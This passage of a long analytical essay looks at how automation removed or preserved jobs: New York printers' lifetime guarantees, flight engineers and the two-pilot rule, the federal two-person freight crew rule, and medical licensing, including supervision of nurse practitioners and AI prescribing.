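On 28 July 1974, Local 6 approved a contract with the Times and the Daily News by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The 11-year contract guaranteed lifetime jobs to everyone with a regular post and to full-time substitutes. Freeman says it covered 1,800 people. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* gives a more exact figure of 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times.

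In return, the publishers could automate without limit, ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained printers, and abolish old work rules. They could also shrink the workforce by attrition, as the railways had done with most of their firemen. To speed up attrition, they offered $2,500 to each printer who agreed to retire. Every printer also got six months' paid "productivity leave", which reduced the number of surplus workers in the building without shortening the working week.

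The Times itself said the contract signalled "a slow slide into oblivion by the printers' union", a comment the federal district court in Manhattan later quoted in *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992). The prediction was accurate. The Times printed its last issue set on Linotype machines on 2 July 1978, and within a few years the composing rooms were what Freeman calls "ghost towns". The ITU survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America. Automation also let managers publish a newspaper while most of its workers were on strike, so the other newspaper unions lost bargaining power too.

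### What a buy-out preserves

Other New York unions made similar bargains. In 1964 the longshoremen, who loaded and unloaded ships, agreed to smaller work gangs as shipping containers came into use. In return, employers guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year to men who regularly reported for work, even when there was no work. The number of registered longshoremen at the port fell from over 35,000 in 1954 to about 8,000 in 1989, while the cargo they moved rose by 50%. In 1978 the pressmen settled a strike on similar principles. According to The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978), "regular" pressmen would get job guarantees and the publishers would get the right to reduce their workforce.

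A buy-out of this kind preserves the income of current members but gives up the role for future workers. It also gives up the power that came with the role, since employers no longer depend on the workers they are paying. Freeman considers the security that printers and longshoremen won for themselves "a magnificent accomplishment", and for people whose trade was disappearing it probably was. Their children could also find other work. New York City gained 321,500 jobs between 1955 and 1969, and many manual workers hoped their children would work in offices. If AI took over office work as well, the next generation would lose much more from a buy-out.

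Even the income was less secure than the printers had expected. The Daily News went bankrupt in December 1991, when 167 of its printers still had lifetime guarantees. The bankruptcy judge's opinion, *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992), puts the cost at about $9.3 million a year, more than the paper's projected loss for 1992. The union conceded that 108 people could do the work, and the newspaper thought it needed 95, or 40 with modest investment. The prospective buyer, Mortimer Zuckerman, refused to take on the guarantees, and his chief negotiator testified that about $1.5 million of new equipment would make all the printers unnecessary.

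The bankruptcy judge allowed the newspaper to reject the contract because otherwise all 1,850 employees would probably lose their jobs. A district judge reversed this decision, finding that the printers had good cause to refuse Zuckerman's final offer, which had arrived late on the night before the hearing. The federal appeals court in New York then sided with the newspaper in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992). The court said it had no convincing answer, "except perhaps that nothing is forever today", to the union's question about what lifetime guarantees meant if nobody honoured them.

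The Christian Science Monitor's *New York Daily News Faces a Possible Union Boycott* reported that the printers soon reached an agreement with Zuckerman. His last offer before the court rulings had been 80 jobs, falling to 15 over about four years. The remaining printers were 58½ years old on average, so a typical one had been about 40 when the union voted for the contract. The promise of a job for life had lasted 18 years, long enough for many of the older printers to retire but not for the younger ones.

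## The flight engineer and the second pilot in airliners

Automation has replaced the legally required flight engineer in airliners, but not the second pilot. From 1948, American rules put a flight engineer on the largest airliners to look after the engines and other systems. In 1981 a presidential panel agreed that new jets could do without one. The requirement for a second pilot is older and remains in force. In 2025 the European regulator put off a proposal to let one pilot fly alone while the other slept.

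### How the flight engineer got a seat

Many American airliners of the 1920s flew with one pilot because they could carry so few passengers that a second pilot's wage was hard to afford. In 1930 the government proposed to require a copilot on three-engine aircraft. It withdrew the proposal after one airline executive called the resulting crew "an economic absurdity", according to a 1981 history in *World*, the staff magazine of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A year later it required a copilot on scheduled aircraft that carried 15 passengers or weighed 15,000 pounds. The airliners that soon dominated the market were heavy enough for the rule to apply.

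The first flight engineers were mechanics. Pan American began carrying one in Latin America in 1933 because the airfields there had few repair facilities, and on some of its later flying boats he could repair the engines in flight. The job changed after the Second World War because the crew of a four-engine airliner had much more to watch and adjust. Pilots counted 188 instruments, levers, switches and similar items in the twin-engine DC-3, and 445 in the DC-6. Lockheed gave its Constellation a separate panel for a flight engineer, who took charge of 395 of the aircraft's 629 items.

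After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote the safety rules at the time, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. Nick Komons, the FAA's historian, calls this "an odd rule". None of the crashes had happened because the plane lacked a flight engineer, and the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of them, was too light for the rule to cover. Weight is also a poor measure of a crew's workload.

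The DC-6 was already flying with two pilots and had no engineer's panel. American Airlines told the Board that there was "nothing whatever for a flight engineer to do" on it. The Board replied that the engineer could sit in the spare seat and provide an extra pair of eyes. The rule's stated purpose was to relieve the pilots of mechanical work, but an engineer in that seat could not reach the controls.

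The Board also left open whether flight engineers should be pilots or mechanics, and rival unions fought over the job. As jets arrived in the late 1950s, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) demanded that pilots fill it. American Airlines had given the job to its mechanics, so to avoid a strike it added a third pilot as a fourth crew member, and other airlines did the same. The extra pilot, soon nicknamed the "featherbird", sat in the observer's seat on full pay with no meaningful duties. The airlines needed nearly six years and a presidential commission to eliminate the position. ALPA's members helped by crossing the flight engineers' picket lines and taking their seats. Many mechanics therefore lost their cockpit jobs to pilots years before automation removed the flight engineer's role.

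### Designing the job away

In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with a test of workload. A manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew could do all the work safely, so it could reduce the required crew by designing a simpler cockpit. Douglas did this with the DC-9, which the FAA approved for two pilots that year. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how Douglas put the flight controls within reach of either pilot and the indicators within view of both, and simplified other systems. Boeing's 737 followed in 1967.

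Later designs automated more of the work. The DC-9-80 had two digital computers, each able to run the whole flight guidance system, and an autothrottle that could manage engine power in every phase of flight. For the 757 and 767, Boeing planned automatic systems to operate the aircraft's equipment, monitor it and report its condition, and expected them to do this more reliably than a third crew member.

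After the rules stopped requiring a third crew member, the unions kept one by contract for a time. In 1970 federal arbitrators ordered a three-person crew on United's 737s for the length of the next contract, and three other airlines accepted the same arrangement. Frontier's pilots gave up the three-person crew in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over it the following year and accepted two-person crews in a 1979 settlement. Only United and Western still flew the 737 with three-person crews.

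### The Task Force of 1981

The FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980, over ALPA's strong objections. On 5 March 1981 President Reagan gave a three-man Task Force 120 days to determine whether two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, and whether approving the jets for two-person crews was consistent with the government's legal duty to promote flight safety.

John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, chaired the panel, and Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general, served with him. They assembled teams of experts with no stake in the dispute, mostly from NASA and the Air Force, to study the accident record, air traffic, cockpit technology, human factors and the approval process. The panel also held ten days of public hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, some with two-person crews and some with three.

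ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third crew member gave an extra margin of safety, though most supporters of a third crew member did not say that two-person aircraft were unsafe. The unions said that two pilots could be overloaded at busy moments, and that a third person could help if a pilot collapsed and watch for other aircraft. They also complained that the FAA's tests counted physical tasks and neglected mental effort. The panel accepted some of this criticism, but said there was no generally accepted way to measure mental effort.

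McLucas and colleagues concluded unanimously that a third crew member on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They reached the same conclusion about the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. In 1980, two-person aircraft made up about 24% of the scheduled airline fleet and flew 42% of passenger departures. The American airlines the panel counted had no fatal accidents that year in more than four million passenger operations.

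The panel also analysed 230 accidents from 1971 to 1980. Aircraft with two-person crews had 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures, against 1.73 for those with three. Per million flight hours, the two-person aircraft had the higher rate, at 1.58 against 0.96. Neither difference was statistically significant. The order changes because the three-person aircraft flew about twice as long per trip, while most accidents happen near airports. Because the aircraft and routes differed so much, the figures could not isolate the effect of the third person.

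Some of the evidence favoured the unions. In a voluntary reporting system, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In near-collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third crew member saw it first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal share, despite having a restricted view. The panel gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them. It also found 59 cases of incapacitation between 1971 and 1980, none of which led to a fatal accident.

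The Task Force therefore showed that leaving out the third person had done no detectable harm, not that the third person had contributed nothing. ALPA wanted the FAA to test each new aircraft with both crew sizes, but the Task Force thought no practical experiment could measure the difference reliably. It also couldn't settle the matter by asking pilots, because those used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two people were as safe, while those used to two-person crews tended to think they were. ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the Task Force's verdict.

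### Proposals to fly with one pilot

Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps, which European regulators call extended minimum-crew operations. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and the proposal would reduce the number needed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out plans to write rules for this in *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. Airliners might later fly with a single pilot for the whole flight.

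EASA commissioned a study of whether the first stage could be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate this. They identified several problems:

- A lone pilot might become incapacitated without anyone noticing. In an earlier simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Available monitoring equipment is less accurate than a colleague.
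- The sleeping pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only 15 to 30 seconds in which to put on an oxygen mask.
- The lone pilot may also fall asleep. In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.
- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. In another experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

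Pilots may also need the toilet during a solo period, which lasted 150 minutes in the experiments, including the time to wake and brief the other pilot.

Other results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers had not given details of their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues could not assess them. Their conclusion leaves open whether a better cockpit could make the proposal safe.

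EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, as *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported in January 2025. In June, after the study's results, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (AIN, 2025) reported that the research had been paused. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits in two-pilot flying first. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

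The FAA requires at least two pilots on airliners. In September 2026 it also ended an exemption that had let one pilot fly older Cessna Citation business jets. The FAA cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the former rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption was 40 years old, and ending it affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Within a month, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

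The two regulators are also working together on cockpit automation. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they announced that their leaders would regularly review this work. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner is registered is responsible for certifying it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation body created by that treaty, does not certify airliners itself.

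Pilots' unions oppose any reduction below two pilots. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, calls the idea "cost-cutting sold as innovation". But Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign that they would. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, believes the single-pilot idea has stalled for now, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*.

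### Why one seat went and the other stayed

After 1965, the need for a flight engineer depended on workload, so each improvement in automation weakened the case for one. But as the Task Force noted, "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots" on large American airliners, however easy they are to fly. A manufacturer that wants to remove the second pilot has to persuade the regulator to change that rule, because a better design is not enough.

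Manufacturers also had much better evidence for two-person crews in 1981 than they have for single pilots today. Two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, often at the same airports as three-person jets. No comparable record exists for large airliners with one pilot, and airlines cannot compile one while the rule forbids such flights. The burden of proof mattered, as it did with the firemen. Flight engineers lost their place because nobody could show that a third person made flying safer, whereas the second pilot has stayed because nobody can show that flying would be equally safe without one.

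The jobs were different too. Engineers could list most of the flight engineer's tasks and automate them one by one. The second pilot also watches the first, which nobody could do in an aircraft with one pilot. The flight engineers were fighting the pilots' union as well as the airlines, whereas cabin crew, air traffic controllers, engineers and ground staff have joined today's pilots in their campaign, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

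### What a pilot who mostly monitors decides

The autopilot does much of the flying during the cruise, and the pilots may go long periods without needing to touch anything. They still have to decide whether to fly around a storm, whether a sick passenger justifies landing early, and where to land. If they smell smoke, they may have to switch off systems one at a time to find the source. One pilot normally flies while the other monitors, and each checks the other's decisions and the automation.

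The monitoring pilot meets the five conditions for a meaningful role better than the railway fireman did. Both pilots can see the instruments and hear air traffic control, and each can see whether the other is sweating or making strange inputs. They usually have time to talk a decision through, though not in a sudden emergency. Both have trained to fly the aircraft. The captain is in command, but many airlines require the other pilot to take control if one fails to respond properly to two spoken messages. Like the fireman, the monitoring pilot has a reason to point out a mistake, because a crash could kill them too.

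The weak point is staying alert. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reported that more than three-quarters of some 7,200 pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey said they had experienced "microsleeps". This is a strong argument against leaving one tired pilot alone, but it also means the second pilot may sometimes be present without checking anything.

How much a flight engineer decided depended on the aircraft. He ran most of the equipment on a Constellation from his own panel, but on a DC-6 without a panel he could only keep a lookout and speak up. The "featherbird" in the fourth seat had a nominal role from the start. The 1948 rule treated both aircraft alike because each weighed more than 80,000 pounds.

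The two-pilot rule keeps pilots employed and making decisions, but it gives them little power over cockpit design. The Task Force recommended adding working airline pilots to the FAA teams that approve new aircraft, which would have given pilots some say in how much of their work a manufacturer could automate.

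## Two-person crews on freight trains

Since June 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, has required most American freight trains to have at least two crew members. Unlike the requirement for two airline pilots, the rule lets a company apply to use one person if that would be "as safe or safer" than using two. Railway companies sued to overturn the rule, but a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026.

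### The engineer and the conductor

American freight trains carried about five people in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer does almost everything that controls the train's movement. The conductor is in charge of the crew, manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. The largest railways (Class I) still run all their main-line trains with at least two people. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule* attributes this to their labour agreements. Some smaller railways use one person, and the Indiana Rail Road has done so since 1997.

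The conductor meets the conditions for a meaningful role better than the fireman did. Conductors have authority over the crew, and because they can lose their certification for unsafe work, they have a reason beyond their own safety to speak up. Federal rules also protect their access to information. Railways now use positive train control, a system designed to prevent collisions, derailments caused by speeding, and trains entering work zones or running through wrongly set switches. The railways' trade association questioned whether the conductor needed a display for it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) explains that the agency had insisted on one because the system was still "an imperfect technology fed by databases that can be corrupted".

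FRA staff had also seen engineers go beyond their authorised stretch of track because they were busy responding to the system's prompts. The companies argued that an engineer working alone could acknowledge electronic instructions by pressing a button while the train was moving. The agency replied that pressing a button does not show that the engineer has understood the instruction.

Some companies would move the conductor to the ground instead of abolishing the job. Union Pacific proposed "expeditors", who would start each day from a home terminal and go out to trains that needed help. Under the FRA's definition, a train with only an engineer aboard has a one-person crew even if a conductor on the ground occasionally assists it. An expeditor would still have a job and could decide how to deal with a broken coupling, but could not notice that the engineer had misread a signal.

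### From Lac-Mégantic to the 2024 rule

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave the area. The next month the FRA asked its safety advisory committee whether crew size affected safety. While the committee was working, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members kept the fire from getting out of control. The committee's working group had not agreed on any recommendations by its deadline in April 2014.

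Neither accident clearly shows that two people are safer than one. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the disaster at Lac-Mégantic. At Casselton, one train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three. The extra crew members helped after the collision but had not prevented it.

The government then changed its position several times:

- In March 2016 the FRA proposed a minimum of two people, with exceptions. It admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.
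- In May 2019, during Donald Trump's first presidency, it withdrew the proposal because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws on minimum crews, the successors of those that had protected firemen.
- In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit struck down the withdrawal. The court held that the FRA had in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide without proper notice, and had not dealt with the safety concerns that most commenters raised.
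- In July 2022, under President Biden, the FRA proposed a two-person minimum again. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour, and issued the final rule in April 2024.

Throughout these years, nobody had good data comparing the two crew sizes. The FRA's accident form did not record how many people were in the controlling cab, although federal accident investigators had asked the agency in 2016 to collect that information. The agency rejected a crew-size rule in 2019 because it lacked the data, then adopted one in 2024 still without it. As with the firemen, the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

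### How the rule works

By default, two people must travel with the train and be able to communicate directly, though one may be outside the cab. To use only one person, a railway must meet conditions that depend on its size and cargo. The strictest conditions apply to trains carrying at least 20 carloads of certain hazardous materials, or even one carload of the most sensitive ones.

| Type of operation | What the railway must do to use one person |
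|---|---|
| Class I freight railway | Obtain special approval |
| Smaller freight railway whose one-person operation was at least two years old when the rule took effect | Notify the FRA; it may go on carrying hazardous materials |
| Smaller freight railway with a newer one-person operation and no such materials | Notify the FRA |
| Smaller freight railway that wants to start carrying such materials with one person | Obtain special approval |
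| Work trains of up to 4,000 tons, helper locomotives, and locomotives without cars | Follow safety procedures and fit an alerter, without notifying the FRA |
| Trains under remote control, and certain passenger and tourist trains | Nothing, because the rule exempts them |

A railway that uses the notice route must write procedures for keeping in touch with the lone crew member and for responding to accidents. It must also fit an alerter, a device that sounds and flashes alarms if the engineer does not use the controls for a set time, and applies the brakes if the engineer still does not respond. At speeds below 20 mph, the set time is about two minutes, long enough for a train going just under 20 mph to travel about two-thirds of a mile. The FRA previously required alerters only on locomotives that ran faster than 25 mph.

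The alerter does a similar job to the dead-man control that let railways take firemen off yard engines in the 1960s. It can stop a train if the engineer collapses, but it cannot help if the engineer is awake and making a mistake.

For special approval, a railway must also submit a risk assessment that lists the hazards of using one person, estimates each risk, and explains how the railway will reduce it. The public then has 60 days to comment. The FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the application, and approves the operation if it finds it at least as safe as one with two people. It may attach conditions, and the railway must report on the operation's safety every year.

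### How automation could remove the second person

Because the test concerns how safe the train is, a railway can try to meet it with better equipment. The FRA listed eight safety functions of a conductor that positive train control does not perform. A railway that automated five of them and assigned the other three to staff on the ground could argue that one person aboard is as safe as two. If the FRA agreed, the railway could take the conductor off the train without any change to the rule.

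This would probably happen gradually. An application must describe a particular operation, including its location, top speed, and maximum number of cars. A railway needs new approval for any material change. The two-person requirement could therefore remain in force while applying to fewer and fewer trains. The FRA also expects its rule to override state laws on crew size, so a state probably could not require conductors on those trains.

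Much depends on which two-person train the FRA uses for comparison. If it compares a highly automated one-person train with today's ordinary two-person train, the comparison will eventually favour the one-person train as automation improves. But if it assumes that the two-person train has the same new equipment, the railway must show that the second person adds nothing, which is much harder.

So far, approval looks hard to get. The railways told the court that the standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and Vantuono also thought one-person operation would become extremely difficult, if not impossible. The FRA acknowledged at the hearing that it expected two people to remain the general rule. But the agency has wide discretion in judging risk assessments, so a future administration could approve applications much more readily without any change to the rule's wording.

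Railways can gather evidence about one-person crews, which airlines cannot do for single-pilot airliners. Smaller railways still run one-person trains, and large ones would have to report on any they got permission to run. But the Federal Railroad Administration did not accept the Indiana Rail Road's experience as a guide for the largest railways, because it has only about 500 miles of track and simpler operations. The agency was also not persuaded by evidence from Europe, where one-person crews are common but freight trains average only about 40 cars, while some American trains are nearly three miles long.

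The FRA had proposed that railways planning automated operations also apply for special approval. It dropped this requirement from the final rule, reasoning that railways would still need waivers or other permission wherever their technology did not comply with existing safety rules. Conductors therefore depend partly on regulations that don't address crew size.

### The court case

Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule. The law allows the FRA to issue safety regulations "as necessary", and the larger railways argued that the agency had to show a two-person minimum was essential to safety. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, held that the phrase gives the agency discretion over when to regulate. Rosenbaum cited an earlier ruling that an agency need not wait for a disaster before acting to prevent one. Serious rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic,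 so the FRA did not have to wait for enough of them to produce reliable statistics.

The majority accepted several reasons for caution. Trains had become longer, and positive train control still had failures and outages. Accidents caused by human error had risen from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train-miles between 2013 and 2022. Research had also suggested that a lone engineer might have too much to attend to.

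The court also gave weight to accounts from railway workers, which were central to the unions' case. A former engineer described a young child on the track who did not respond to the horn and bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn the child, and the engineer said this saved the child's life. Others said a second person could help a tired or sick colleague, or open a crossing blocked by a stopped train so an ambulance could pass.

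Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, saying that the FRA had relied on the same research reports it had found inadequate in 2019 and had not identified any accident caused by having one crew member instead of two. In her view, it was relying on "the allegedly commonsense notion that two are better than one". The majority answered that the 2019 withdrawal no longer counted as agency policy once the Ninth Circuit had struck it down, and that in any case the FRA had adequately explained its new decision.

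Branch's criticism of the accident figures is persuasive. The largest railways already had two people on their main-line trains, so the rise in human error cannot show that one-person crews are more dangerous. But the lack of accidents attributed to one-person crews is not strong evidence for the railways' case, because in the United States mostly smaller companies have used such crews.

The judges also disagreed about costs. *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024) reported that the railways had told the court labour costs would surge under what they called "one of the most consequential rulemakings in the history of American railroading". The FRA put the cost at only $6.6 million over ten years, down from as much as $27.7 million for its 2016 proposal. About two-thirds of the new figure was for alerters and none was for conductors' wages, because the agency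 reasoned that railways could avoid extra labour costs by getting approval for one-person crews.

Branch called it absurd to require more labour and ignore its cost. The majority replied that the 2016 estimate had included only about $2 million in net labour costs, so leaving out wages could not explain most of the fall. That answers the railways' point about the two estimates, but the railways must still pay any conductor the rule keeps on a train that would otherwise run without one. If the rule really costs less than $1 million a year, it is therefore preserving very few jobs.

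### Support from both parties

The Biden administration issued the rule and began defending it in court, and the second Trump administration continued the defence. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), the engineers' union, said that the Trump administration deserved "full credit" for the victory. According to NTU's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, Obama and Biden appointed the two judges in the majority, while Trump appointed Branch, whose dissent went against his administration.

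Unions still want Congress to write the requirement into law, because another administration could repeal the regulation. SMART-TD, the conductors' union, calls for a federal statute, "not a reversible rule or regulation", in *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act Builds Momentum*. In February 2026, four Republican and four Democratic senators introduced a Railway Safety Act that would require two-person crews. An earlier version, prompted by a train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, had stalled, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act* (2026).

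In May a Republican-led House committee voted 54–11 to add the Act to a large transport bill. Trump had endorsed it that week while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterms, Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported. Railways and other businesses said the safety measures would cost them billions and raise consumer prices, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

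Congress had not passed the transport bill by the November elections. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged the next Congress to abandon it and begin again. A statute requiring two-person crews would protect conductors' jobs from a change of policy at the FRA, but it would protect them from better automation only if it left out the "as safe or safer" exception.

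## Medical licences: supervised nurses, AI therapists and AI prescribers

American states license only people to practise medicine, so a software company cannot normally apply to do a doctor's work, whereas a railway can apply to run a freight train without a conductor. Utah made a partial exception in January 2026, when it let an AI system renew prescriptions. A model law now circulating among state legislatures would go further and license AI companies as healthcare providers. Illinois, by contrast, has reserved psychotherapy for people. States have long experience of a required medical sign-off, because many made nurse practitioners work under a doctor's supervision. More than half have since dropped that requirement.

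### How a licence reserves work for people

A state's medical practice law makes it an offence to perform acts such as diagnosing an illness or prescribing a drug without a licence. The acts a licence allows are its holder's scope of practice. A doctor's scope covers nearly all of medicine. A nurse or pharmacist is allowed to do fewer things, some of them only under a doctor's supervision.

The licence also ties each act to a person who can be penalised for doing it badly. Doctors must keep patients' information confidential and act in patients' interests, and a licensing board can suspend those who don't. A patient can also sue for malpractice if the treatment was worse than a reasonably careful practitioner would have given.

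Many other rules depend on the licence. A pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of someone authorised to prescribe it, insurers generally pay only licensed providers, and many states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine. A state that wanted AI to replace doctors would have to change most of these rules too.

But a licence places few requirements on how its holder should reach a decision. A doctor may sign a prescription that software drafted, or approve treatment that somebody else chose. The supervision of nurse practitioners gives the best evidence of how much judgement doctors exercise in such cases.

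### What supervising doctors did

A nurse practitioner is a nurse with further training, usually a master's degree, who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. In states that restrict the role, the nurse needs a written agreement with a doctor. As AAFP's *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians* explains, the restrictions vary by state and may cover certain drugs or the right to run an independent practice. The sign-off can be a simple quota. Guidance from Saint Louis University tells doctors to sign off 20% of the narcotic prescriptions a nurse practitioner writes. North Carolina requires two meetings a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician supervision of NPs faces scrutiny in North Carolina*, and sets no limit on how many nurse practitioners one doctor may supervise, according to Turitzin (2025), in *How many nurse practitioners can a physician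 supervise in North Carolina?*

*The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Martin and Alexander, 2019) is the largest survey of how this worked. In late 2017 it covered 8,701 nurses with advanced training, four-fifths of them nurse practitioners, in 29 states that restricted at least one type of advanced nursing role. About 57% said their supervising doctor reviewed medical records. At least once a month, half talked to the doctor in person and 62% were in touch by phone, text or email.

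Yet 94% of the nurses had discussed at least one patient with a doctor on their team in the past month. Asking for help when they thought they needed it happened much more reliably than the checking. Such a consultation can improve a decision, but it cannot catch a mistake the nurse hasn't noticed, because the nurse chooses which cases the doctor hears about.

A later survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners in North Carolina found even less checking. According to JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, 45% said the doctor never reviewed their notes or care plans, and 35% said the doctor had not been at their practice site in six months. About 60% disagreed that supervision helped them practise effectively.

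Nurses have an interest in showing that supervision is worthless, and neither survey asked the doctors. Martin and Alexander work for the council of state nursing boards, and the two North Carolina researchers are nurse practitioners. Still, nurses can more reliably report whether a doctor has ever been in the building than whether the doctor was useful.

Supervision also did not reliably go to the nurses who needed it most. *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners* (Rudner and Kung, 2017) found that doctors reviewed fewer records for experienced nurses on average. But some nurses with no experience had no oversight, while some with more than 20 years' experience had a great deal.

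### What the signature cost

One in five nurses in Martin and Alexander's survey said that they or their employer paid a doctor for the agreement. Those who paid themselves typically paid $650 to set it up and $500 a month to keep it. One reported a set-up fee of $50,000. More than half of the nurses in nurse-run clinics reported a fee.

Fees were also more common where supervision was harder. About 13% of nurses reported a fee when the doctor worked in the same office, compared with 35% when the doctor worked outside their town. This is probably partly because a doctor in the same office often has the same employer, who already pays for the doctor's time. But nurses early in their careers were not significantly more likely to pay than experienced ones, although we would expect them to be if the fee bought closer checking for beginners.

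States have tried to prevent abuse of these payments. The New York State Education Department's *Collaborative practice with physicians* says a nurse practitioner may pay a doctor fair market value for chart reviews and advice, but not a share of the nurse's income. This stops doctors from taking a share without doing any work, although somebody would still have to check that the reviews took place. In Australia, *Experiences of nurse practitioners and medical practitioners working in collaborative practice models* reports that, under the public insurer's rules, doctors had to sign off certain care plans and received the payment for them, though the nurse practitioner typically spent most of the time with the patient.

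The rules also affected which patients could get care. A third of the American nurses said their agreement significantly restricted what they could do for patients. The share was 43% in states that regulated how far away the doctor could be and 30% in states that did not. When a doctor retired or moved, some nurses needed more than six months to find another, but North Carolina allows 30 days to do so. These are correlations, and the restrictive states may differ in other ways, but the rural nurses who most often paid fees also worked where doctors are scarce.

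### Did supervision protect patients?

Martin and Alexander say many studies have found that nurses with advanced training get results comparable to doctors'. The evidence they cite is weaker than this suggests, because some of the studies, judging by their titles, are mainly about other matters, such as how many nurse practitioners a state has or whether consumers would accept one. Their list also includes a randomised trial from 2000 that compared primary-care patients treated by nurse practitioners with patients treated by doctors.

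Even a good trial of that kind doesn't show whether supervision helps, which is what a legislature needs to know. If nurses do as well as doctors, they might be competent on their own, or a doctor might have corrected them when it mattered. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers would have to compare similar nurses with and without it. A supervisor who never opens a chart is unlikely to have corrected much, so the surveys make a large benefit from routine checking implausible. They don't rule out a benefit from having a doctor available to call.

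*Views and experiences of nurse practitioners and medical practitioners with collaborative practice*, a review of research from several countries, links good working relationships to shorter waits, better prescribing and lower costs. But it also finds that what the law calls collaboration is often only referrals and an occasional consultation.

### How states dropped the requirement

Florida tightened its supervision rules in 2006. In 2011 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (2011), which enforces competition law, commented on a bill to loosen some of them. The state made a broader change in March 2020, letting nurse practitioners with at least 3,000 hours of clinical practice in the previous five years work without a doctor's supervision. By 2026 more than half the states allowed some form of unsupervised practice, Smith (2026) reports in *With expanded scope, where do NPs practice?*,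 written for the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation.

The AMA opposes these laws and argues that they have not delivered what supporters promised. Florida limited independent nurse practitioners to primary care, where doctors were in short supply. According to JUCM, only 39% of a random sample of 328 independent practices provided primary care, and 59% worked in other fields. This is a fair criticism of Florida's enforcement, but it doesn't show whether patients were harmed. It also means that the conditions a state sets when it repeals a supervision requirement may not hold once supervision ends.

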